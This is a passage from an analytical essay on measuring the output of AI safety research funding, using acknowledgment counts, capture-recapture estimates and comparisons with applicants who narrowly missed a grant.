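But a fixed list can produce a fall in the tracked share even if the field has not changed in the way the developers suggest. Suppose 40 of 100 papers in one year have links to safety organisations, all of them on the list. A few years later there are 400 papers, of which 100 have links to the same organisations and another 60 have links to newer ones missing from the list. The tracked share falls from 40% to 25%, while the true share is still 40%.

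Coefficient Giving's change of name could have the same effect, and NeurIPS 2026 has not yet taken place. I suspect the developers are at least partly right, because the number of safety papers has grown so quickly that outsiders must have written many of them. To test this, someone could take random samples of 100 papers without a tracked link from 2026 and 100 from earlier years, and record every safety organisation and funder named in them. If the 2026 papers contain many more unlisted names, the list is out of date.

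### Correcting the 120

The 120 can be wrong in two ways as a count of papers that name Open Philanthropy. Some of the links may be false, and the search may have missed others. The correction has the same form as the earlier one for acknowledgment errors:

true links = observed links × precision ÷ recall

The tracker's developers give neither precision nor recall for funders. For illustration, suppose it has the precision of 0.96 and recall of 0.73 that Dalsgaard and colleagues measured for Web of Science. Then about 158 papers name Open Philanthropy (120 × 0.96 ÷ 0.73).

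The count of 158 still leaves out supported papers whose authors never mentioned the grant. If 70% of supported papers acknowledge the funder, the total is about 225 (158 divided by 0.7). The 70% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have measured the actual share. The calculation also assumes that every grant named in a paper contributed to it.

Neither 158 nor 225 is an estimate that anyone should quote. The borrowed recall comes from a test of all kinds of funders in a database, while the tracker's program searched for particular names in the papers. "Open Philanthropy" is distinctive and easy to find, so the true recall might be much higher than 0.73. It might also be lower if the list lacks the new name. Keeping precision at 0.96, other plausible values give very different totals:

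| Share of supported papers that name the funder | Recall of 0.73 | Recall of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 316 | 256 |
| 70% | 225 | 183 |
| 90% | 175 | 142 |

A reader can replace the borrowed values by checking a sample by hand, as Dalsgaard and colleagues did. They also published their notes on each paper, so others can dispute individual decisions.

Precision is easy to estimate. Suppose someone reads 50 of the 120 papers and finds that 48 acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy. The estimated precision is 96%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 99%. With so few papers, it would be simpler to read all 120 and remove this uncertainty.

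Estimating recall requires reading some of the roughly 2,180 papers in which the tracker did not find Open Philanthropy. Suppose 4 papers in a random sample of 300 name it. Scaling up gives 29 missed papers, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 74. If 115 of the original links are correct, the corrected total is 144, with a range of 123 to 189, which is wide given the work of reading 300 papers.

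The sample is inefficient because missed links are rare. A better method is to search all 2,180 papers for "Open Phil", "Coefficient Giving", "Good Ventures" and similar names, read every match, and use a random sample only to look for links this wider search misses. The sample should include enough papers from 2026 to test the new name separately. For a single funder, this amounts to redoing the count, which is often quicker than correcting someone else's when the text is available.

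### A second list from grantees

Reading a paper can't reveal a funder that its authors left out. That requires a second source, and the obvious one is the grantees. They could list the papers that their Open Philanthropy grants supported, and we would keep only the safety papers from the same conferences and years. We could then use the overlap between their list and our own to estimate how many papers are missing from both.

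Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace this method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark. Lincoln independently used it for waterfowl in 1930. Webster and Kemp wanted to know how many papers a literature search had missed, which is close to our problem.

Let N be the unknown number of supported papers. The acknowledgment list has n1 of them, the grantees' list has n2, and m papers are on both. If a paper's presence on one list has no bearing on its chance of being on the other, the acknowledgment list should contain the same share of the grantees' papers as it does of all supported papers:

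m ÷ n2 = n1 ÷ N

Rearranging this gives N = n1 × n2 ÷ m.

The tracker's acknowledgment list has 120 papers. Suppose grantees report 90 papers, 60 of which are on that list. The list then contains two-thirds of the grantees' papers. If it also contains two-thirds of all supported papers, the total number of supported papers is 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180. The two lists together contain 150 different papers, so about 30 are missing from both.

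The 180 needs no further correction for missing acknowledgments, because the two-thirds already accounts for both papers that omit the funder and papers in which the program overlooked it. Dividing by 70% again would count the same omissions twice.

The simple formula gives no idea of its own uncertainty. Webster and Kemp derive an exact average for the number of missed items, under the assumption that every total is equally likely beforehand:

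average number missed = (n1 − m + 1) × (n2 − m + 1) ÷ (m − 2)

In our example this gives 33 missed papers instead of 30, with a standard deviation of about 10. That difference hardly matters, but the choice of formula matters a lot for a small funder. Suppose we compare the Long-Term Future Fund's 10 papers with 8 from its grantees, and 4 are on both lists. The simple formula gives a total of 20 papers, 6 of them missed, while Webster and Kemp's gives about 18 missed papers with a standard deviation of 23. There is too little data here for the method, and it would be better to publish the two lists without an estimate.

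### Lists that are not independent

The assumption that one list has no bearing on the other is the weak point. Conscientious grantees probably acknowledge their funder more often and also answer more emails about their papers. This invented example gives exactly the same three counts as before, but the true total is 210:

| | Careful grantees | Other grantees | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported papers | 120 | 90 | 210 |
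| On the acknowledgment list | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| On the grantees' list | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| On both | 54 | 6 | 60 |

The formula works within each group. For careful grantees it gives 90 × 72 ÷ 54 = 120, and for the others 30 × 18 ÷ 6 = 90. Applied to both groups together, it gives 180, which is 30 too few. Careful grantees supply most of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. If researchers can divide the grantees into sensible groups, such as professors and independent researchers, they should estimate each group separately and add the results.

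Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose a funder already has the acknowledgment list and asks its grantees mainly for papers not on it. The overlap might fall from 60 to 40, and the formula would give 270.

A useful way to describe the dependence is with an odds ratio. Here it compares the odds that a paper acknowledges the funder if the grantee reported it with the odds if the grantee did not. A ratio of 1 means that the lists are independent. The number of papers missing from both lists is the original 30 multiplied by this ratio:

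| Odds ratio | Missing from both lists | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 165 |
| 1 | 30 | 180 |
| 2 | 60 | 210 |
| 3 | 90 | 240 |

Two lists alone can't show which row is right. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) proposes setting limits on the odds ratio from whatever is known about the lists, then calculating a range that also allows for chance. For safety grants, limits of 1 and 3 seem reasonable to me, since careful people tend to do both things. Before allowing for chance, those limits give a range of 180 to 240 papers, which reflects the uncertainty better than 180 alone.

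A third list would help test the dependence. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, because the same hospital doctors often code a diagnosis and report the case to other registers. For a safety funder, the third source might be the notes its staff took during calls with grantees.

Web of Science would not be a good third list. Like the tracker, it depends mainly on acknowledgments, so a paper that never names the funder is likely to be missing from both. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* deals with a similar problem by combining two closely related sets of official death records into one list and comparing that with church records. It likewise makes sense to merge all the acknowledgment-based sources before comparing them with the grantees' list.

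*Scholarly outputs of EU Research Funding Programs* (Mugabushaka, Baglioni and colleagues, 2021) compares two lists of links between papers and projects in Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme. Grantees reported about 130,000 links, while OpenAIRE, a public database that mines papers for grant numbers, had 185,000. Each list had links that the other lacked, with about 14,000 only in the grantees' data and about five times as many only in OpenAIRE.

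Those figures imply an overlap of roughly 116,000 links. The two-list formula would then give a total of about 207,000, only 8,000 more than the two lists contain between them. This is weak evidence that the lists are almost complete, because each was partly a copy of the other. The grantees' reporting form came prefilled with papers from OpenAIRE, and grantees only had to tick the relevant ones. Every three months, the reporting system sent the grantees' papers back to OpenAIRE.

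### Errors in what grantees report

Grantees' lists can also contain papers that the grant did not support. In the Horizon 2020 data, one large project on graphene reported about 1,000 publications, most of which acknowledged other EU projects. Another project, meant to help a Bulgarian university work with foreign partners, reported over 200. Some of these acknowledged other funding but not the project. The project may have helped with them in some way, but the papers don't show it.

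Official databases have similar problems. *A protocol for tracking scholarly output* describes an attempt to count papers from a US programme of COVID-19 research. The National Institutes of Health's public grants database often included papers from an earlier parent grant, which exaggerated the new projects' output, so the evaluators decided to build their own list.

Papers wrongly included on the grantees' list inflate the two-list estimate. Suppose 15 of the 90 reported papers in our example had no support from the grant, and none of them is on the acknowledgment list. The correct calculation is 120 × 75 ÷ 60 = 150, not 180. Failing to match two versions of the same paper also inflates the estimate. If five of the 60 shared papers had changed their titles and nobody noticed, the estimate would rise from 180 to 196. Researchers should merge versions and check the reported papers before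 using the formula.

Missing reports are common too. *A bibliometric analysis of NOAA's Office of Ocean Exploration and Research* (Belter, 2012) collected papers supported by this US funder. Grantees were supposed to report their publications, but some didn't. The funder emailed all its grantees, and about 40% replied. Belter also searched databases, publishers' websites and Google Scholar for the funder's name and grant numbers.

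Of the 409 papers in the final set, authors had first identified 171, and the searches added the other 238. The searches also found most of the 171, but missed some that didn't acknowledge the funder. A safety funder that relied only on its grantees to identify papers could easily miss half of them.

Belter doesn't give the exact overlap, which greatly affects the two-list estimate. The estimate would be about 640 if the searches had found just over half of the authors' 171 papers, and close to 409 if they had found nearly all of them. Anyone who combines two sources should publish how many papers each source found and how many both found, since readers can't work this out from the total.

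Mugabushaka also notes that grantees' reports often stop when the grant ends. In Belter's data, most papers matched to a grant appeared within five years of the award, but some took up to ten. A list that grantees made in 2026 would probably miss some papers from 2024 grants, even if every grantee replied.

Grantee reports are still valuable for conference papers, because publishers supply little funding data for them. Mugabushaka, Baglioni and colleagues found that 23% of 2019 journal articles in Crossref had funding information, but only 2% of conference papers did. Asking the authors may be the only practical way to find support that a conference paper does not mention.

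### The closure of Researchfish

Elsevier's Researchfish, one of the largest collections of grantee reports, will close on 31 July 2027. It will delete each funder's data 12 months after that funder's contract ends or on the closing date, whichever comes first. Funders can keep using what grantees have already reported to them, including anything already public.

The closure affects more than 90 funders, according to Harrison and Demes in *After Researchfish*. One is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which pays for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. In *Reporting your project's outcomes*, UKRI asks lead researchers to report every year until at least five years after a project ends. The next reporting period runs from 1 February to 11 March 2027. Projects that began in 2025 will therefore still have to report long after Researchfish closes, and the change of system could create a gap or a jump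 in their paper counts.

Anyone planning to study UK safety grants with these reports should save a dated copy of the public data before the closure. They may also want to ask UKRI which records it will keep. The closure would not affect most of the philanthropies in the tracker, because their grantees' reports were never in a shared public system.

Harrison and Demes argue that open databases can take over linking papers to grants. They have an interest in that outcome because they work for two such databases, Europe PMC and OpenAlex, but part of the system already exists. Researchers with a grant from any of 35 funders can link a paper to its grant when they deposit it in Europe PMC, and those links then pass to OpenAlex. Europe PMC covers the life sciences, so AI safety grantees would need to use OpenAlex or their funder's own system. Harrison and Demes also ask funders to publish lists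 of their awards, which would help with philanthropic grants as much as public ones.

They plan to show researchers a list of likely papers, found partly by text mining, and ask them to confirm the links. This would save time and probably bring in more replies. It would also repeat the problem with the Horizon 2020 forms, because grantees would be most likely to report the papers that a search of acknowledgments had already found. Grantees could instead enter their papers from memory before seeing the suggestions, which would keep the second list useful for estimating omissions. The database would need to record which papers came from each step.

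## Whether an acknowledged grant produced the paper

Even a complete list of the papers a grant supported doesn't show how many exist because of the grant. That depends on what the researchers would have done without the money.

### How a true link can mislead

Sometimes the work was well under way before the grant started. Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020), in *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, examined 27,016 new grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded from 2008 to 2014. Of the roughly 456,000 papers that researchers had linked to these grants, nearly 16,000 (3.5%) came out before the project's start date. The share of papers that the grants contributed little to is probably higher, since a paper published two months after the start date also describes mostly earlier work. Riley and colleagues point out that investigators can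 link any grant to a paper, however loosely the two are related.

Another funder might have paid for the same work. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for safety research suggested other funders to its applicants, including Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute. Suppose a professor applied to both Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, and either would have paid for the whole project. The paper would thank whichever one did, but it would have existed without that funder's grant. One funder's effect is just as hard to isolate when several contribute to the same paper. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* credits six sources of financial support, and losing one of them might have stopped the project or only meant one fewer experiment.

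A grant can also change what researchers work on without increasing how much they publish. Open Philanthropy welcomed people who had barely thought about its call's topics, and its staff wrote that they had seen many researchers switch into safety. Such a switch may be all a safety funder wants from a grant. But an acknowledgment doesn't show whether a paper came from a switch or whether a long-standing safety researcher would have written it anyway.

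### Seven papers, four or none

In this invented example, a research group receives a safety grant and publishes the same number of papers as before:

| Papers per year | Before the grant | After the grant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 4 | 8 | +4 |
| Other papers | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| All papers | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Papers that acknowledge the grant | 0 | 7 | +7 |

If we counted acknowledgments, we would credit the grant with seven papers, but the number of safety papers rose by only four and the total didn't rise. Even if all seven are safety papers, at least three of them fall within the four a year that the group was already writing.

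An auditor who wants to know what the money supported should count all seven papers. A philanthropy that wants more safety research would count the four extra safety papers. A science ministry that wants more research of any kind would count zero, because those four replaced four papers on other subjects, which may or may not have been a good exchange.

Even the four assumes that the group would have gone on writing four safety papers a year without the grant. That is doubtful in a field growing as fast as AI safety. Suppose similar groups that had no grant went from four safety papers to seven over the same period. The estimated effect of the grant is then:

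(8 − 4) − (7 − 4) = 1 paper

Economists call this method difference in differences. If the similar groups had instead dropped from four safety papers to three, the estimate would be five. Both estimates depend on the assumption that the funded group would have followed the same trend as the others without the grant.

A research group that applies for a safety grant has often already decided to do more safety research, so comparing grantees with groups that never applied would attribute the effect of that decision to the grant. Applicants who narrowly missed the grant are a much better comparison group, because they wanted to do similar work and reviewers rated their proposals nearly as highly.

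### Researchers who just missed a grant

*The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) made such a comparison for the NIH's standard research grant, the R01. It used all applications from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. NIH reviewers score each application, and the agency mostly funds those with the best scores first until the money runs out. Researchers whose applications score just on either side of the cutoff should therefore be similar, apart from their chance of getting the grant.

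The NIH doesn't follow the scores strictly, so some applicants below the cutoff get a grant and some above it don't. If officials make these exceptions for especially promising researchers, comparing the winners with the losers would exaggerate the effect. Jacob and Lefgren dealt with this by using the cutoff itself to predict who would be funded. Close to the cutoff, the calculation is roughly:

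effect of a grant = difference in average papers ÷ difference in the share funded

Suppose 80% of applicants just above the cutoff get a grant and 20% of those just below it do. If the applicants above the cutoff publish 0.6 more papers on average, dividing by the 0.6 difference in grant rates gives an effect of 1 paper per grant.

Jacob and Lefgren estimated that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. That implies about 14 papers without the grant and 15 with it. An ordinary regression on the same applications produced a similar estimate.

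Counting linked papers would suggest a far larger effect. The NIH grants that Riley and colleagues studied had an average of 17 linked papers each. At that average, a $1.7 million grant would cost $100,000 per linked paper, but the full $1.7 million for the one additional paper.

The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years, and Riley and colleagues included a second type of grant and apparently counted papers that appeared more than five years after the grant started. A few grants with hundreds of papers also raise their average. But these differences probably explain only part of the gap, because the two figures measure different things. A researcher who publishes 15 papers could correctly acknowledge the grant in ten of them even if it led to only one extra paper.

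Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect to competition among funders, since researchers who miss an NIH grant can find money elsewhere. Their estimate therefore measures what one NIH grant adds when other funding is available, and it doesn't show that research funding as a whole achieves little. When a rejected applicant wins another funder's grant, a third researcher may lose out, and the comparison doesn't count the papers that researcher would have written.

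The estimate also applies best to applicants near the cutoff, and the strongest applicants may respond differently. A more serious limitation for a safety funder is that the estimate counts publications on any subject. The research group in the earlier example would have shown no effect, even though it doubled its safety papers. A repeat of the study for AI safety should count safety papers separately.

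Nobody seems to have measured how much grants affect the output of AI safety papers, and the effect could vary a lot between grantees. A professor with several possible funders is probably in much the same position as the NIH applicants. An independent researcher whose alternative is an ordinary software job might write no safety papers without a grant, so the effect could be much larger.

*The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) also found a small effect. It studied New Zealand's Marsden Fund, which chooses its grants in two rounds. Funding was associated with 3–5% more publications a year, and with 5–8% more when papers were weighted by citations. The study found no systematic evidence that reviewers' assessments predicted which second-round applicants would do well, which makes unfunded second-round applicants a fairer comparison group.

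### What acknowledgments add to an evaluation

An evaluation of a funding call still needs a list of what the grantees produced, and acknowledgments are a good place to start. Hicks, Coil and colleagues (2019), in *Network analysis to evaluate the impact of research funding*, evaluated a $51 million programme in which the Sloan Foundation tried to build a new field, the microbiology of buildings. They searched for acknowledgments in the grantees' papers, added relevant papers from Google Scholar, and asked the grantees to check the list. The grantees removed some papers that hadn't come from the programme and added others, which brought the list to 327 papers.

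Hicks and colleagues then compared the funded authors with 698 prolific authors who published in the same journals. The funded authors formed a more tightly connected network of co-authors, which was one of the programme's aims and which a count of papers can't show. Some of that closeness may come from how the researchers chose the two groups, since any author of at least two programme papers counted as funded. The comparison authors also may not have wanted a grant, so they are a weaker comparison group than rejected applicants would be.

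Once there is a list, each paper's date can help rule out an effect of the grant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, which acknowledges the Alignment Project, appeared in September 2026, about seven months after the UK government announced the programme's first grants on 20 February. But according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants were due to hear the decision in November 2025 and ideally start within two weeks of signing an agreement. The authors may therefore have had the grant before it was announced. An evaluator should use the start date in the agreement if the funder will share it.

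The methods and models a paper uses can also help show when the work was done. The midtraining paper's experiments build on a method that another group published in 2026, so the authors probably did much of the work that year, which makes it more plausible that the grant contributed. If a paper appeared a month after an award and used only models from two years earlier, it would be more likely that the grant did not contribute.

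Acknowledgments also reveal co-funders, whom the evaluator can then ask about. The midtraining paper thanks both Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project. Its authors could say whether either grant would have been enough by itself and, if not, what they would have dropped. Their answers would be better evidence than the acknowledgment alone, though they would still be guesses, and people may give too much credit to a funder they hope to approach again.

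### Too early to count the Alignment Project

Papers can take years to appear, so a recent funding call will look less productive than it is. The first papers from the Sloan programme came out in 2008, four years after its first grants. The number of active grants peaked in 2014 and the number of papers in 2016. On average, the first paper linked to an NIH grant appeared 15 months after the project began.

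*Researcher, research thyself?*, a study of British non-profits that fund research on dogs' health and welfare, used its own data to decide which grants were too recent to judge. In mid-2023, its authors plotted how many grants from each award year had at least one peer-reviewed paper. The number fell from 33 for 2018 to 16 for 2019, which suggested that some papers from the later grants had not yet been published. They therefore excluded every grant from 2019 onwards, including some that were more than four years old.

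AI research moves faster, partly because authors post preprints, but December 2026 would still be too early to count the Alignment Project's papers. The UK AI Security Institute recommended projects of up to two years, so one that began in March 2026 could run until March 2028, and its last paper might not reach a conference until the end of that year. A reasonably full count will probably have to wait until 2029. Open Philanthropy's call is only slightly further along, and its single projects could also last up to two years.

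An early count would also favour some of the Alignment Project's backers over others. The projects the institute funds directly are meant to be much shorter than the rest, so they should produce papers first. The count could favour some subjects too. Among the NIH grants, the first paper took 22 months on average in behavioural and social science and 14 months in other fields. The Alignment Project funds economists as well as mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, and a slow start by the economists wouldn't mean that their grants had failed.

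The best way to compare an old call with a new one is to count papers over the same number of months from each grant's start. For example, if the older call has 40 papers after three years but had only 10 after its first, and the newer call has 15 after one year, the newer call is ahead so far.

UK AISI could also prepare a comparison with rejected applicants before the papers arrive. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so 41 shortlisted teams were rejected. The application form asked each team for its five most relevant earlier outputs and invited a link to a profile such as Google Scholar. An evaluator could use those profiles to count the safety papers each team had published before the funding decision. Outsiders would need the institute's help, because it doesn't appear to have published the rejected teams' names.

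The comparison would have weaknesses. All the shortlisted teams spent about four weeks improving their proposals with a member of the institute's staff, so the rejected teams also received some of the programme's benefits. Some of them will have found other funding. The groups are also small. If the number of safety papers per team had a standard deviation of four, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 1.6 papers either way. An effect of one paper per team, like the one Jacob and Lefgren found, could easily go undetected.

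### When a simple count is enough

Comparisons with rejected applicants are rare partly because they need records that funders seldom share. Jacob and Lefgren needed data on everyone who had applied to the NIH, and no outsider could assemble the same for Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Acknowledgments are mostly public, so a small team can count them with little effort, publish every link for others to check, and repeat the count each year under the same rules.

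For many purposes, a count of acknowledgments with known errors is enough. Someone mapping the field may only want to know which funders are active or when a new one arrived. A student looking for a grant may want to know who has supported work on interpretability. Neither needs to know what would have happened without the money.

A funder can also use a count to decide which grants to look at more closely. The NIH considers the share of grants with no linked papers when it assesses its review panels. Only 2.4% of the grants that Riley and colleagues studied had no linked paper within five years, so the exceptions are easy to follow up. A safety philanthropy could do the same by contacting grantees whose projects ended two years ago without a paper that acknowledges its funding. Some will have written papers and left out the acknowledgment, while others may have used the money for training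 or software and never planned a paper.

Dividing a funder's grants by its acknowledged papers gives a misleading price for a new paper. In the invented example, a $700,000 grant would appear to produce papers at $100,000 each. The cost would be $175,000 per paper if we counted only the four extra safety papers. If similar groups had raised their output by three papers, only one paper would be due to the grant, and it would have cost the full $700,000.
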